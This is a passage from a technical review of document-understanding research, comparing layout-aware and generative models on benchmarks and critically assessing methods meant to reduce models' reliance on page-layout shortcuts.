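It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the regions. The improved model had extra fine-tuning, and El Hachem and colleagues do not report results for a model with the same fine-tuning but no regions. The detector also had its own training data, which the paper describes as overlapping with the kinds of document of interest, so it may have been trained on pages similar to those that were new to the parser.

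NoveltySet is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how its pages differ from the training pages. As evidence that they do differ, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's image features, and it distinguished the two sets of pages almost perfectly. Any consistent difference in appearance, such as print style or image quality, could produce that result.

### Output that never ends

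Generative parsers sometimes write the same sentence or table row over and over. LayoutLMv3 can't fail this way because it only labels words that are already there. A small error on a dense part of the page typically starts the loop. Each repetition makes another more likely, because the model predicts its next word partly from what it has just written.

El Hachem and colleagues counted these loops on 26,000 pages from seven industries, treating any output that passed 5,000 tokens without ending as a failure. The average failure rate fell from 3.9% to 2.4% when the prompt included regions. It fell from 7.4% to 3.6% on human-resources documents and from 4.6% to 1.5% on English financial documents, two of the groups least like the training pages. The rate on computer-science documents started at 0.9% and hardly changed.

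The researchers did not check whether the finished outputs were correct. A model that left out three quarters of a page and then stopped would count as a success, so the low loop rates don't mean the original model handled most of these pages well.

### Attention and missing detections

To see how the model used the added regions, the researchers measured its attention as it generated output. Attention peaked on the regions in the prompt when the model generated tags and coordinates, and shifted to the image and the preceding text when it generated the words. This fits the two-step account, but some of the pattern would appear anyway because the model copies the coordinates from the prompt. The researchers also took the maximum over all layers and attention heads, so a single head could produce a peak even if the others barely attended to that region. They treat the mechanism as a hypothesis.

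Detectors miss some regions, so the researchers also tried randomly discarding regions at a rate of 0.3. F1 was 85.6, compared with 85.4 when they kept all the regions. But they did this only on DocLayNet, where the original model scored 84 with no regions, so discarding some could hardly lower the score. The same test on NoveltySet would be much more informative, because the regions made a difference of 55 points there.

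### Guessing words from the language

A generative model can also guess a word from the words before it instead of reading it, a shortcut unrelated to layout. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this on DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page image into a small number of visual tokens. When they replaced ordinary text with random strings of letters, precision fell from 88.00 to 19.84 in the mode with the strongest compression and from 97.93 to 61.70 in a mode with more visual tokens. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional character-recognition system, dropped only about 5 points, to 89.53.

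MinerU, a small parser that locates text before reading it, scored below 10 in this test because its detector marked the entire page as a single region.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled the inner letters of about 7% of the words on English pages. This raised the word error rate of the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 by 6.90 points. When olmOCR-2, another small parser, misread a scrambled word, it restored the original word 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash never did this, and its error rate rose by only 0.13 points, so the behavior isn't inherent in generative models.

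These pages all had a plain layout, so unusual wording alone can make a generative model do worse on an unfamiliar document. A form full of surnames and reference numbers has little context from which the model can guess the text.

### Electricity invoices on an unseen template

The older text-and-layout models often scored much lower on templates held out of training. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, asked whether large language models avoid this drop. They used synthetic Spanish invoices, generated by filling in templates modelled on real companies' bills.

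In 2024, Sánchez and a colleague built a classical system for the same dataset. It converted each invoice to plain text and classified each word from the five words on either side. Its precision was 91.86% on templates seen in training and 67.20% on a new template, T7. The system received no coordinates, but it could still depend on page layout through word order.

Gómez and Sánchez converted the invoices to Markdown, a text format that marks headings and tables, before giving them to the language models. The prompt included three worked examples from templates T1, T2 and T4, which have tables and a tidy structure. They tested the models on T3, T5 and T6, which scatter the information over columns. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a precision of 95.24%, and Mistral-small, with 24 billion parameters, reached 91.50%. Both found nearly all the fields, with recall above 98%.

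The two results come from different templates, so the difference may be due to T7 being harder. Templates do vary in difficulty. Without worked examples, Gemini's precision ranged from 77.67% on T5 to 86.91% on T1, and Mistral's from 68.70% to 82.98% on the same two. But the language models' test included T5, the hardest of the six, and the spread of 9 to 14 points across templates is much smaller than the gap of 24 to 28 points between the language models and the classical system. The language models probably generalise better, though by an unknown amount.

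Both models read text converted from the pages rather than the page images. Gómez and Sánchez attribute the poor results on T5 to the conversion, which scrambled its dense columns. The conversion program therefore had to handle part of the layout problem. It also missed text in margins and graphics, and the researchers excluded fields missing from the converted text from the scores, so a company using this method would do somewhat worse than the scores suggest.

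### The same forms for old and new models

Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025), in *Problem Solved?*, compared both generations of model on the US registration forms from VRDU. They fine-tuned LayoutLMv3 and ERNIE-Layout on the forms but used the larger models without fine-tuning. The table gives F1 scores, which count answers with small spelling differences as correct.

| Model | Input | Known template | New template |
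|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | page image | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | page image | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | recognised text with positions | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| ERNIE-Layout | text, layout and image | 66.3 | 39.7 |
| LayoutLMv3 | text, layout and image | 60.3 | 19.4 |

The large models' scores hardly change between the columns. These models seem to have received no worked examples, so the "known" template was no more familiar to them than the new one, and similar scores are expected if the two sets of forms were equally hard. The more useful result is that both image-reading models scored around 90 without any training on this task, though they may have seen these designs in pre-training because the forms are public government filings.

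The measured drop for LayoutLMv3 is probably too large. The copy that Colakoglu and colleagues trained scored only 60.3 on known templates, compared with about 90 for the same model in the original VRDU experiments, so it was already weak before the template changed.

### Fifteen models on eleven kinds of task

In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision-language models, most of them from 2025, on extracting fields from page images. One part of the benchmark has 4,472 documents from existing datasets, including SROIE, CORD and FUNSD. These documents cover 11 uses, from tax records to postal labels. The other part has 1,661 artificial documents in English and Chinese, which GPT-4o designed and wrote as web pages. An extracted value counts as correct only if every character matches.

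| Model | Existing datasets, average | English receipts | English contracts | English invoices | English forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4 | 93.6 | 79.9 | 87.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 80.9 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7 | 41.6 | 63.9 | 44.2 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 79.1 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 67.3 | 61.5 |
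| SmolVLM2, 2.2 billion parameters | 20.9 | 36.5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 11.6 |
| Mean of all 15 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 62.5 | 55.9 | 51.7 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that receipts are easiest for every model because their layouts are regular, and that forms are hardest because theirs are fragmented. The English averages support this, but only 10 of the 15 models did best on receipts and only 11 did worst on forms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on receipts.

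Most models did better on English contracts than on forms, even though the contracts have more fields on average (17.9 against 15.9), so the number of fields doesn't explain why forms are hard. Layout is a plausible reason for the gap, since contracts are mostly running text. For some models, though, language mattered more than document type. GPT-5, for example, scored 80.6 on English receipts and 39.6 on Chinese ones.

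Ji and colleagues describe a typical error they call "layout perception failure", in which a model reads the words correctly but takes them from the wrong place. In their example, a model asked for an address returns a nearby line. This resembles the reading-order model's false links to the nearest element, but it happened without bounding boxes in the input. The model may also have returned the wrong line for other reasons, such as the line looking like part of an address.

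### Small parsers and large models on new pages

Small specialised parsers do very well on OmniDocBench. The *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026) gives the 0.9-billion-parameter GLM-OCR a score of 94.62 on version 1.5, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 90.33. *FinixDoc* (2026) also found very large general models weaker on this benchmark, especially at reading order and reconstructing tables.

The advantage looks less secure on newer pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages that language models wrote from scratch, to reduce the risk that systems had already trained on them. Each page has a clean image and two degraded versions, one of them a real photograph or a compressed screenshot. The overall score averages the scores for text, formulas and tables, as on OmniDocBench.

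| System | Kind | OmniDocBench v1.5 | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, photographed or shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR | small parser | 94.62 | 68.65 | 58.31 |
| MinerU2.5 | small parser | 90.67 | 74.90 | 59.15 |
| TeleOCR | specialised parser | – | 87.16 | 69.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | general model | – | 83.04 | 74.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | general model | – | 82.99 | 75.27 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general model | – | 79.97 | 75.73 |

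GLM-OCR scored 26 points lower on the clean new pages than on OmniDocBench, and MinerU2.5 scored 16 points lower, so GLM-OCR went from ahead of MinerU2.5 to behind it. If the new pages were only harder, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts. GLM-OCR's larger drop suggests that it fits the older benchmark's pages more closely, although the cause could be their wording, formulas or style as much as their layout. TeleOCR, a specialised parser, had the best clean score of all 58 systems, so specialised parsers as a group have not fallen behind.

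General models handled poor images better than parsers that process a page in several stages. Their scores fell by an average of 9.30 points between the clean pages and the photographed or shared ones, compared with 14.23 for the parsers. The content and page design were identical in both versions, so these losses come from image quality. Some leading general models were relatively weak at reading order, which the overall score leaves out. GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 60 on it, compared with 75 for TeleOCR.

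Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. DocBench*, found the opposite on reading order. On 4,514 difficult book pages, GPT-5.5 had a reading-order edit distance of 0.17 (lower is better), against 0.30 for MinerU and 0.71 for PaddleOCR. All the models had low overall scores. GPT-5.5 scored 61.94, Claude Opus 4.6 60.19, Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.13 and MinerU 54.37, though MinerU did best on tables.

These scores are weak evidence of how the models perform on ordinary pages, because Yang and colleagues chose documents on which three systems disagreed. They describe those three as separate from the systems under test, but MinerU, PaddleOCR and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in both groups. When the three disagree about a page, at least one of them is wrong, so the selection probably lowered their scores relative to the other models'.

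Scores varied widely by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 96 on its three best subjects (biography, young adult fiction and drama) and about 35 on its three worst (reference, design and medicine). Nearly every system did badly on reference books. Likely causes include their dense layouts, specialised notation and tables that continue over several pages.

Newer models score higher on many standard tasks. In *ParseBench-2* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored above 90 on most measures. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) reports that many extraction systems now exceed 95% on most existing benchmarks, but its own collection of less common documents was difficult for all the coding agents and specialised extraction services it tested.

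## Experiments that change the model or its training to reduce reliance on layout

If a layout signal misleads a model, weakening that signal should improve the decisions that depend on meaning. Researchers can test this by changing the model or its training. An improvement would be better evidence that the signal causes errors than a collection of errors alone.

The improvement has to appear on documents with unfamiliar layouts. Suppose a model always picks the lower date on the swimming club's forms and scores 90% on an ordinary test, and a new training method raises the score to 94%. The model may have started using the words, or it may have learned a better rule about position, such as picking the upper date on pages with the wide margins of the older form. Only a test on a redesigned form would distinguish these two explanations.

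Most research on changing models or their training to reduce reliance on layout reports only ordinary test scores. But Chen et al. tested their models on documents from an unfamiliar publisher, and those trained on more publishers did better. He et al. tested Mixup and Deep CORAL on altered and unfamiliar forms and found no consistent gain from either method.

### Reading order and attention in ROAP

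Xie, He and Song (2026), in *ROAP*, tried to correct two supposed weaknesses of text-and-layout models: the models have no explicit reading order, and image patches may draw attention away from the words. ROAP adds a component for each weakness to an existing pre-trained model, which learns to use them during fine-tuning.

The first component works out a reading order from the boxes alone. It straightens a tilted page, counts how many boxes cover each height, and cuts the page into rows wherever the count stays low across a wide enough gap. The required width depends on the typical size of the boxes on that page and how much they vary. The algorithm then cuts each row into columns and keeps alternating directions until it can cut no further. Each token i gets a position r_i in the resulting order.

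For each pair of text tokens, the model sorts the difference r_i − r_j into one of several ranges and looks up a learned number for that range, B_ij. The attention score becomes

(q_i · k_j + gB_ij) / √d,

where g is a learned weight. Zhang and colleagues' reading-order links enter attention in almost the same way, but ROAP needs no hand-labelled links.

The second component strengthens attention among text tokens. It shrinks the matrix of text-to-text attention scores to a small grid, such as 64 by 64, passes it through a small convolutional network, and enlarges the output to full size. The model multiplies this output by another learned weight and adds it to the text-to-text scores only. Attention weights sum to 1, so raising these scores leaves less attention for the image. For example, if a word's attention is 40% on text and 60% on image patches, and the added term doubles the unnormalised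 weight of all the text, the text's share rises to 80/140, or 57%.

The table gives F1 scores with each component and with both.

| Model | Added component | FUNSD labelling | CORD labelling | FUNSD linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | none | 90.20 | 96.73 | 72.03 |
| LayoutLMv3 | reading order | 91.08 | 97.82 | 72.57 |
| LayoutLMv3 | text attention | 90.84 | 97.89 | 72.72 |
| LayoutLMv3 | both | 91.50 | 97.99 | 73.14 |
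| GeoLayoutLM | none | 92.01 | 96.34 | 88.10 |
| GeoLayoutLM | reading order | 92.31 | 96.64 | 88.27 |
| GeoLayoutLM | text attention | 92.14 | 96.57 | 88.35 |
| GeoLayoutLM | both | 92.96 | 97.05 | 88.57 |
| LiLT | none | 88.42 | 96.09 | 63.35 |
| LiLT | both | 88.46 | 96.19 | 63.49 |

On CORD, either component alone gave LayoutLMv3 most of the total gain, so their effects overlap. LayoutLMv3's labelling gains of about 1.3 points are well above the 0.2-point variation that Zhang and colleagues found between repeated runs. Its linking gain of 1.11 is less certain because they found a standard deviation of 1.19 for that model and task.

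### Whether ROAP weakens layout

The reading-order component adds layout information because it computes the order from the boxes. The text-attention component reduces the influence of the image but keeps the boxes, so position can still affect the scores between text tokens.

LiLT, which uses boxes but no image patches, gained almost nothing from ROAP. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that ROAP works by reducing interference from the image. The result also counts against the idea that ROAP reduces reliance on boxes. LiLT lost 19 points when He and colleagues moved text on the page, while LayoutLMv3 lost 5, so LiLT had more to gain from relying less on boxes.

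The image explanation also has problems. LiLT also received the reading-order component, which needs no image and, when used alone, raised LayoutLMv3's labelling score on FUNSD by 0.88 points. When He and colleagues deleted the image input from LayoutLMv3, its FUNSD score barely changed, though it should have risen if the image patches had been doing much harm.

The best evidence that ROAP corrects a shortcut comes from a single FUNSD form containing a table. The ordinary LayoutLMv3 labelled most of the table's first column as questions, while the version with ROAP correctly labelled those words as answers. The same mistake could occur on the club's form if it ended with a table of family members, with "Name" and "Age group" in the top row and "Rosa Lind" and "Adult" underneath. "Rosa Lind" is an answer, but it is on the left with a short text beside it, where the rest of the form has questions.

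Xie and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model had learned to expect questions in the first column, and they credit the text-attention component with the correction. That is plausible, but they compared the ordinary model with the full version of ROAP, so the reading-order component may be responsible instead. They also don't report how many such errors occurred across the 50 test forms.

Their other example is one attention head on one form, where the highest attention weight rose from 0.58 to 0.68. Attention in this head also linked the end of one table row to the start of the next, which they describe as following the logical reading order. ROOR's annotators deliberately left such links out of tables with grid lines.

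The researchers fine-tuned and tested each model on the same dataset, either FUNSD or CORD, so the paper includes no tests on out-of-domain documents. They left transfer without further training to future work. ROAP may not transfer easily, because its text-attention component uses separate networks for different text lengths. The longest range was 512 tokens for FUNSD but only 288 for CORD, so fine-tuning on CORD's receipts would not have included longer pages.

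### Several word orders instead of one

Text-and-layout models number the words on a page in sequence. In a scanned document, this numbering is a layout signal, because a program usually derives it from the words' bounding boxes. The numbering can be wrong, and a model trained on only one kind of ordering may depend on that ordering.

*XYLayoutLM* (Gu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by training a model on several plausible reading orders for the same page. It used an older version of the page-cutting method, which splits the page at any completely empty gap. Before cutting, the program draws a random number v for each box and direction, and shifts the box by 5v pixels in that direction if v is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

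A small shift in one word's position can change the whole reading order. In the price list, the row with "Adult" and "£6" might be 3 pixels above the row with "Junior" and "£3". The program normally cuts between the rows and reads "Adult, £6, Junior, £3". If "Adult" moves down by 4 pixels, there is no longer a gap between the rows, so the program has to cut between the columns first and reads "Adult, Junior, £6, £3".

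Gu and colleagues compared the options using LayoutXLM on Chinese and Spanish forms from XFUN, a multilingual counterpart to FUNSD.

| Word order in training | Chinese labelling | Chinese linking | Spanish labelling | Spanish linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own order | 89.24 | 70.73 | 75.50 | 68.96 |
| No order information | 88.42 | 69.41 | 74.77 | 66.82 |
| One order, from cutting the page | 89.03 | 72.81 | 75.62 | 71.75 |
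| Varied orders, shifts of 5v pixels | 90.23 | 73.89 | 76.00 | 72.13 |
| Varied orders, shifts of 10v pixels | 87.02 | 69.20 | 73.99 | 68.94 |

Most of the gain in linking came from replacing the dataset's order with a better one. Varying the order added about 1 point on Chinese forms and 0.4 on Spanish ones. Larger shifts erased these gains, presumably because the orders stopped making sense. Removing the order lowered all four scores, so the dataset's imperfect order helped the model more than it misled it.

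The full XYLayoutLM also computes its order embeddings from neighbouring tokens. Averaged over XFUN's seven languages, it scored 82.04 in labelling and 67.79 in linking, compared with 80.56 and 64.32 for LayoutXLM. Gu and colleagues tested it only on the usual FUNSD and XFUN forms, so their results do not show whether training with varied orders helps on an unfamiliar kind of page.

### Position numbers that restart in each segment

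*LayoutMask* (Tu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) removed information about the order of segments by restarting the word numbering in each one. The model then has to infer which segment comes next from the boxes and the words.

On FUNSD, each restart also marks the start of an entity, so this change may do more than weaken an unreliable signal. The comparison by Tu and colleagues shows how much these boundary cues could matter.

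| Numbering | Boxes | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous through the page | word | 82.17 | 95.95 | 96.02 |
| Continuous through the page | segment | 91.61 | 96.69 | 96.20 |
| Restarts in each segment | word | 91.65 | 95.86 | 96.54 |
| Restarts in each segment | segment | 92.30 | 96.68 | 96.56 |

With word boxes, which don't show entity boundaries, restarting the numbers raised the FUNSD score by 9.5 points. Switching to segment boxes while keeping the numbering continuous gave almost the same gain. The simplest explanation is that restarted numbering and segment boxes both reveal where entities begin and end. Tu and colleagues explain the effect of the boxes this way, but they credit the numbering with helping the model learn reading order. The simpler explanation also fits the large drop in LayoutMask's score when Jiang and colleagues tested it without the official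 segments. Restarting the numbers gave no such gain on CORD, perhaps because scores with word boxes were already near 96.

The results on SROIE are better evidence that continuous numbering can mislead a model. With segment boxes, restarting the numbers raised the score for totals from 92.73 to 94.02, while the scores for the other three fields hardly changed. In one example, a receipt prints the same amount several times in a mixture of rows and columns, so a single order through the page doesn't reliably indicate which one is the total. However, the gain is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and most of SROIE's test receipts have familiar templates.

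The researchers also swapped segments within randomly chosen lines of the SROIE test receipts. With 30% of lines affected, the score of the model with continuous numbering fell from 96.20 to 93.44 overall and from 96.54 to 88.12 on addresses, which often run over several lines. The restarting numbers don't depend on segment order, so swaps can't affect them. This shows that the model with restarting numbers is robust to one kind of recognition error, on receipts that are otherwise unchanged.

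LayoutMask's pre-training also hides the positions of some words and has the model predict those positions, the reverse of LayoutLM's task. This raised the FUNSD score from 92.30 to 92.77 and the other two scores by less. These gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

### Neighbour graphs and very small training sets

A model trained on only a few pages has little chance to learn that the same field can appear in different places. *Towards Few-shot Entity Recognition in Document Images* (Krishnan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LAGER for this situation, which adds a graph network after LayoutLMv2 or LayoutLMv3. The network updates each word's vector using the vectors of neighbouring words, without using their coordinates again.

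One version of the graph connects each word to its four nearest words. The other sends out rays from each word in six directions, 60 degrees apart, and connects the word to the four nearest words that each ray crosses. If the whole page shifts or shrinks evenly, the neighbours stay the same.

The researchers trained each model on 1 to 10 documents, repeated this with six random selections, and tested on the full test sets. The table gives the average F1 for LayoutLMv3 alone and with each graph.

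| Training documents | FUNSD, no graph | FUNSD, nearest | FUNSD, six directions | CORD, no graph | CORD, nearest | CORD, six directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.85 | 31.49 | 28.23 | 41.33 | 43.64 | 42.36 |
| 2 | 50.43 | 54.09 | 51.61 | 52.41 | 53.79 | 53.51 |
| 5 | 72.07 | 74.30 | 75.22 | 62.49 | 63.80 | 63.58 |
| 10 | 79.24 | 80.77 | 80.81 | 69.97 | 70.53 | 70.18 |
| All | 89.92 | 90.23 | 90.34 | 81.95 | 82.14 | 82.09 |

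The graphs usually raised scores by 1 to 3 points when training data was scarce and made little difference with the full training set. The choice of training documents often affected scores more than the graph did, but all the models used the same selections, so the consistent direction of the gains is fairly convincing. The CORD results come from an unusually weak model, since LayoutLMv3 scores about 96 on that dataset in other studies.

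To test robustness, Krishnan and colleagues changed the boxes on the test pages. Shifting them all by 20 units did little damage, but halving every coordinate lowered LayoutLMv3's scores by 18 to 25 points on FUNSD and 13 to 18 on CORD. On the club's form, halving would move "Valid until:" from (100, 200, 220, 220) to (50, 100, 110, 110) and shrink everything else towards the same corner, as if someone had scanned a small form on a large sheet. The words stay the same and every answer is still beside its question, so the intended rule still works. This makes the test clearer evidence of a layout shortcut than moving one piece of text, which can change the right answer. However, the models were fine-tuned on two to six documents, and a larger training set might reduce the damage.

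LAGER prevented only part of this loss. With five training documents, the nearest-word graph reduced the drop on FUNSD from 24.9 points to 17.1, but with four documents, only from 18.4 to 18.0. One likely reason is that the graph network takes its word vectors from LayoutLMv3, which computes them using the altered coordinates.

Krishnan and colleagues report that the drop was smaller with LAGER in every case, but their results include 7 exceptions in 60 comparisons, most of them small. Their rotation test is also hard to interpret because they describe turning the page by 8 degrees, but their formula turns each box about its own corner, which would leave the boxes almost where they were.

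All the test pages came from FUNSD and CORD, so the experiment covers familiar documents in altered positions. A new page design would change which words are neighbours, and therefore the graph. KNN-Former, which also links neighbouring text, had mixed results on identity documents from new countries.

### Varying layout or text in the training pages

Researchers can also change the training pages instead of the model. Ying, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Annotation*, describe several ways to disturb layout while keeping the text and its labels, including shuffling blocks of text, stretching the distances between words, and adding noise to the boxes. *LOCR* (2024), which introduced a model for transcribing pages, used noise with a standard deviation of half the length of a box's side. For the 120-by-20 box around "Valid until:", the standard deviation would be 60 units horizontally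 and 10 vertically.

Training with random noise in the box coordinates prepares a model for inaccurate boxes, but it may not prepare it for a redesign, which moves a field to the same new place on every copy. Zhang and colleagues also used random distortion in their adversarial fine-tuning, and they did not test the resulting model on new designs.

Counterfactual training would target the shortcut more directly. The club could print each training form twice, with the date lines in both orders, and keep the same label for each date. The lower date would then be the expiry date only half the time, while the date beside "Valid until:" would always be the expiry date. A model could no longer reduce its errors by relying on a date's vertical position.

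Changing the text but keeping the layout can increase a model's reliance on layout. *Generating Synthetic Invoices via Layout-Preserving Content Replacement* (2025) describes a program that keeps an invoice's design and replaces its wording with text from a language model. Varied names might make a model less likely to memorise suppliers the way VT5 did. But if the club made 100 such copies of one form, the expiry date would be in the same place on all of them, so the positional rule would be right on every copy.

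*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its training pages include real layouts filled with new content and pages that a layout engine composes freely, splitting or moving elements that don't fit. Training separate models on each kind and testing them on unfamiliar designs would show whether varying the layout is what helps.

The choice of designs to imitate also matters. *DocDjinn* (Lamott, Saifullah and colleagues, 2026) sorts real documents into clusters and gives examples from them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which writes new pages with labels. A cluster of n documents is chosen with probability proportional to n^α. Suppose the club's 900 current forms and 100 older ones make two clusters. With α = 1, 90% of the examples come from the current design, so picking the lower date remains a good rule. With α = 0, each design supplies half the examples, and the rule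 is no better than chance.

Lamott and colleagues aim to match the source dataset, and test their method on eleven standard benchmarks. With 100 real training documents, it reached on average 87% of the performance of training on the full real dataset. This is useful when labels are scarce, but a good match to the source dataset also preserves any shortcut in it.

Sometimes a change in layout should change the label. *Complex Layout Classification in the Wild* (2026) classifies pages by their layout, so it blurs the text and keeps the lines that separate parts of the page. It also reflects pages and, where a layout is asymmetric, changes the label to match. Do-GOOD would have needed a similar check that its labels were still correct after it moved headers.

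Some recent work trains models to use layout more. *Infinity Parser* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards correct layout, including on unfamiliar document types. On OmniDocBench, the model trained with reinforcement learning did better on text, tables, formulas and reading order. This fits the finding that Granite-Docling improved when its prompt included page regions, although *Infinity Parser* changed the training method as well as the reward.

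### Reading a block without the rest of the page

*Information Extraction from Visually Rich Documents using LLM-based Organization of Documents* (Bhattacharyya, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLOCKIE, a system that removes most of the page's layout from the final decisions. A language model first divides the page into blocks that make sense on their own. For example, "SUB TOTAL 28.000" can be a block, but "COCONUT JELLY (L), 4.000" cannot, because only the line above shows that it is an extra for a particular drink. The model then reads each block separately, with the most similar blocks from training documents as examples, and combines the results.

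BLOCKIE has the model read one block of a document at a time, so a rule such as "the total is near the bottom" is of little use. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BLOCKIE scored 98.83 on CORD, compared with 95.72 for the same model given whole-document examples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested BLOCKIE on unseen formats and report that it handles them well. BLOCKIE also adds worked reasoning and several extra steps, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from hiding the rest of the page. A closer control would keep those steps and tell the model where on the page each block came from.

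The Spanish invoices that Gómez and Sánchez used would suit such a test. The dataset has 30,000 training documents in six templates and 45,000 test documents in nine templates, three of which don't appear in training. The templates present the same kinds of information in different arrangements, so researchers could compare a method's gain on the six familiar templates with its gain on the three new ones.
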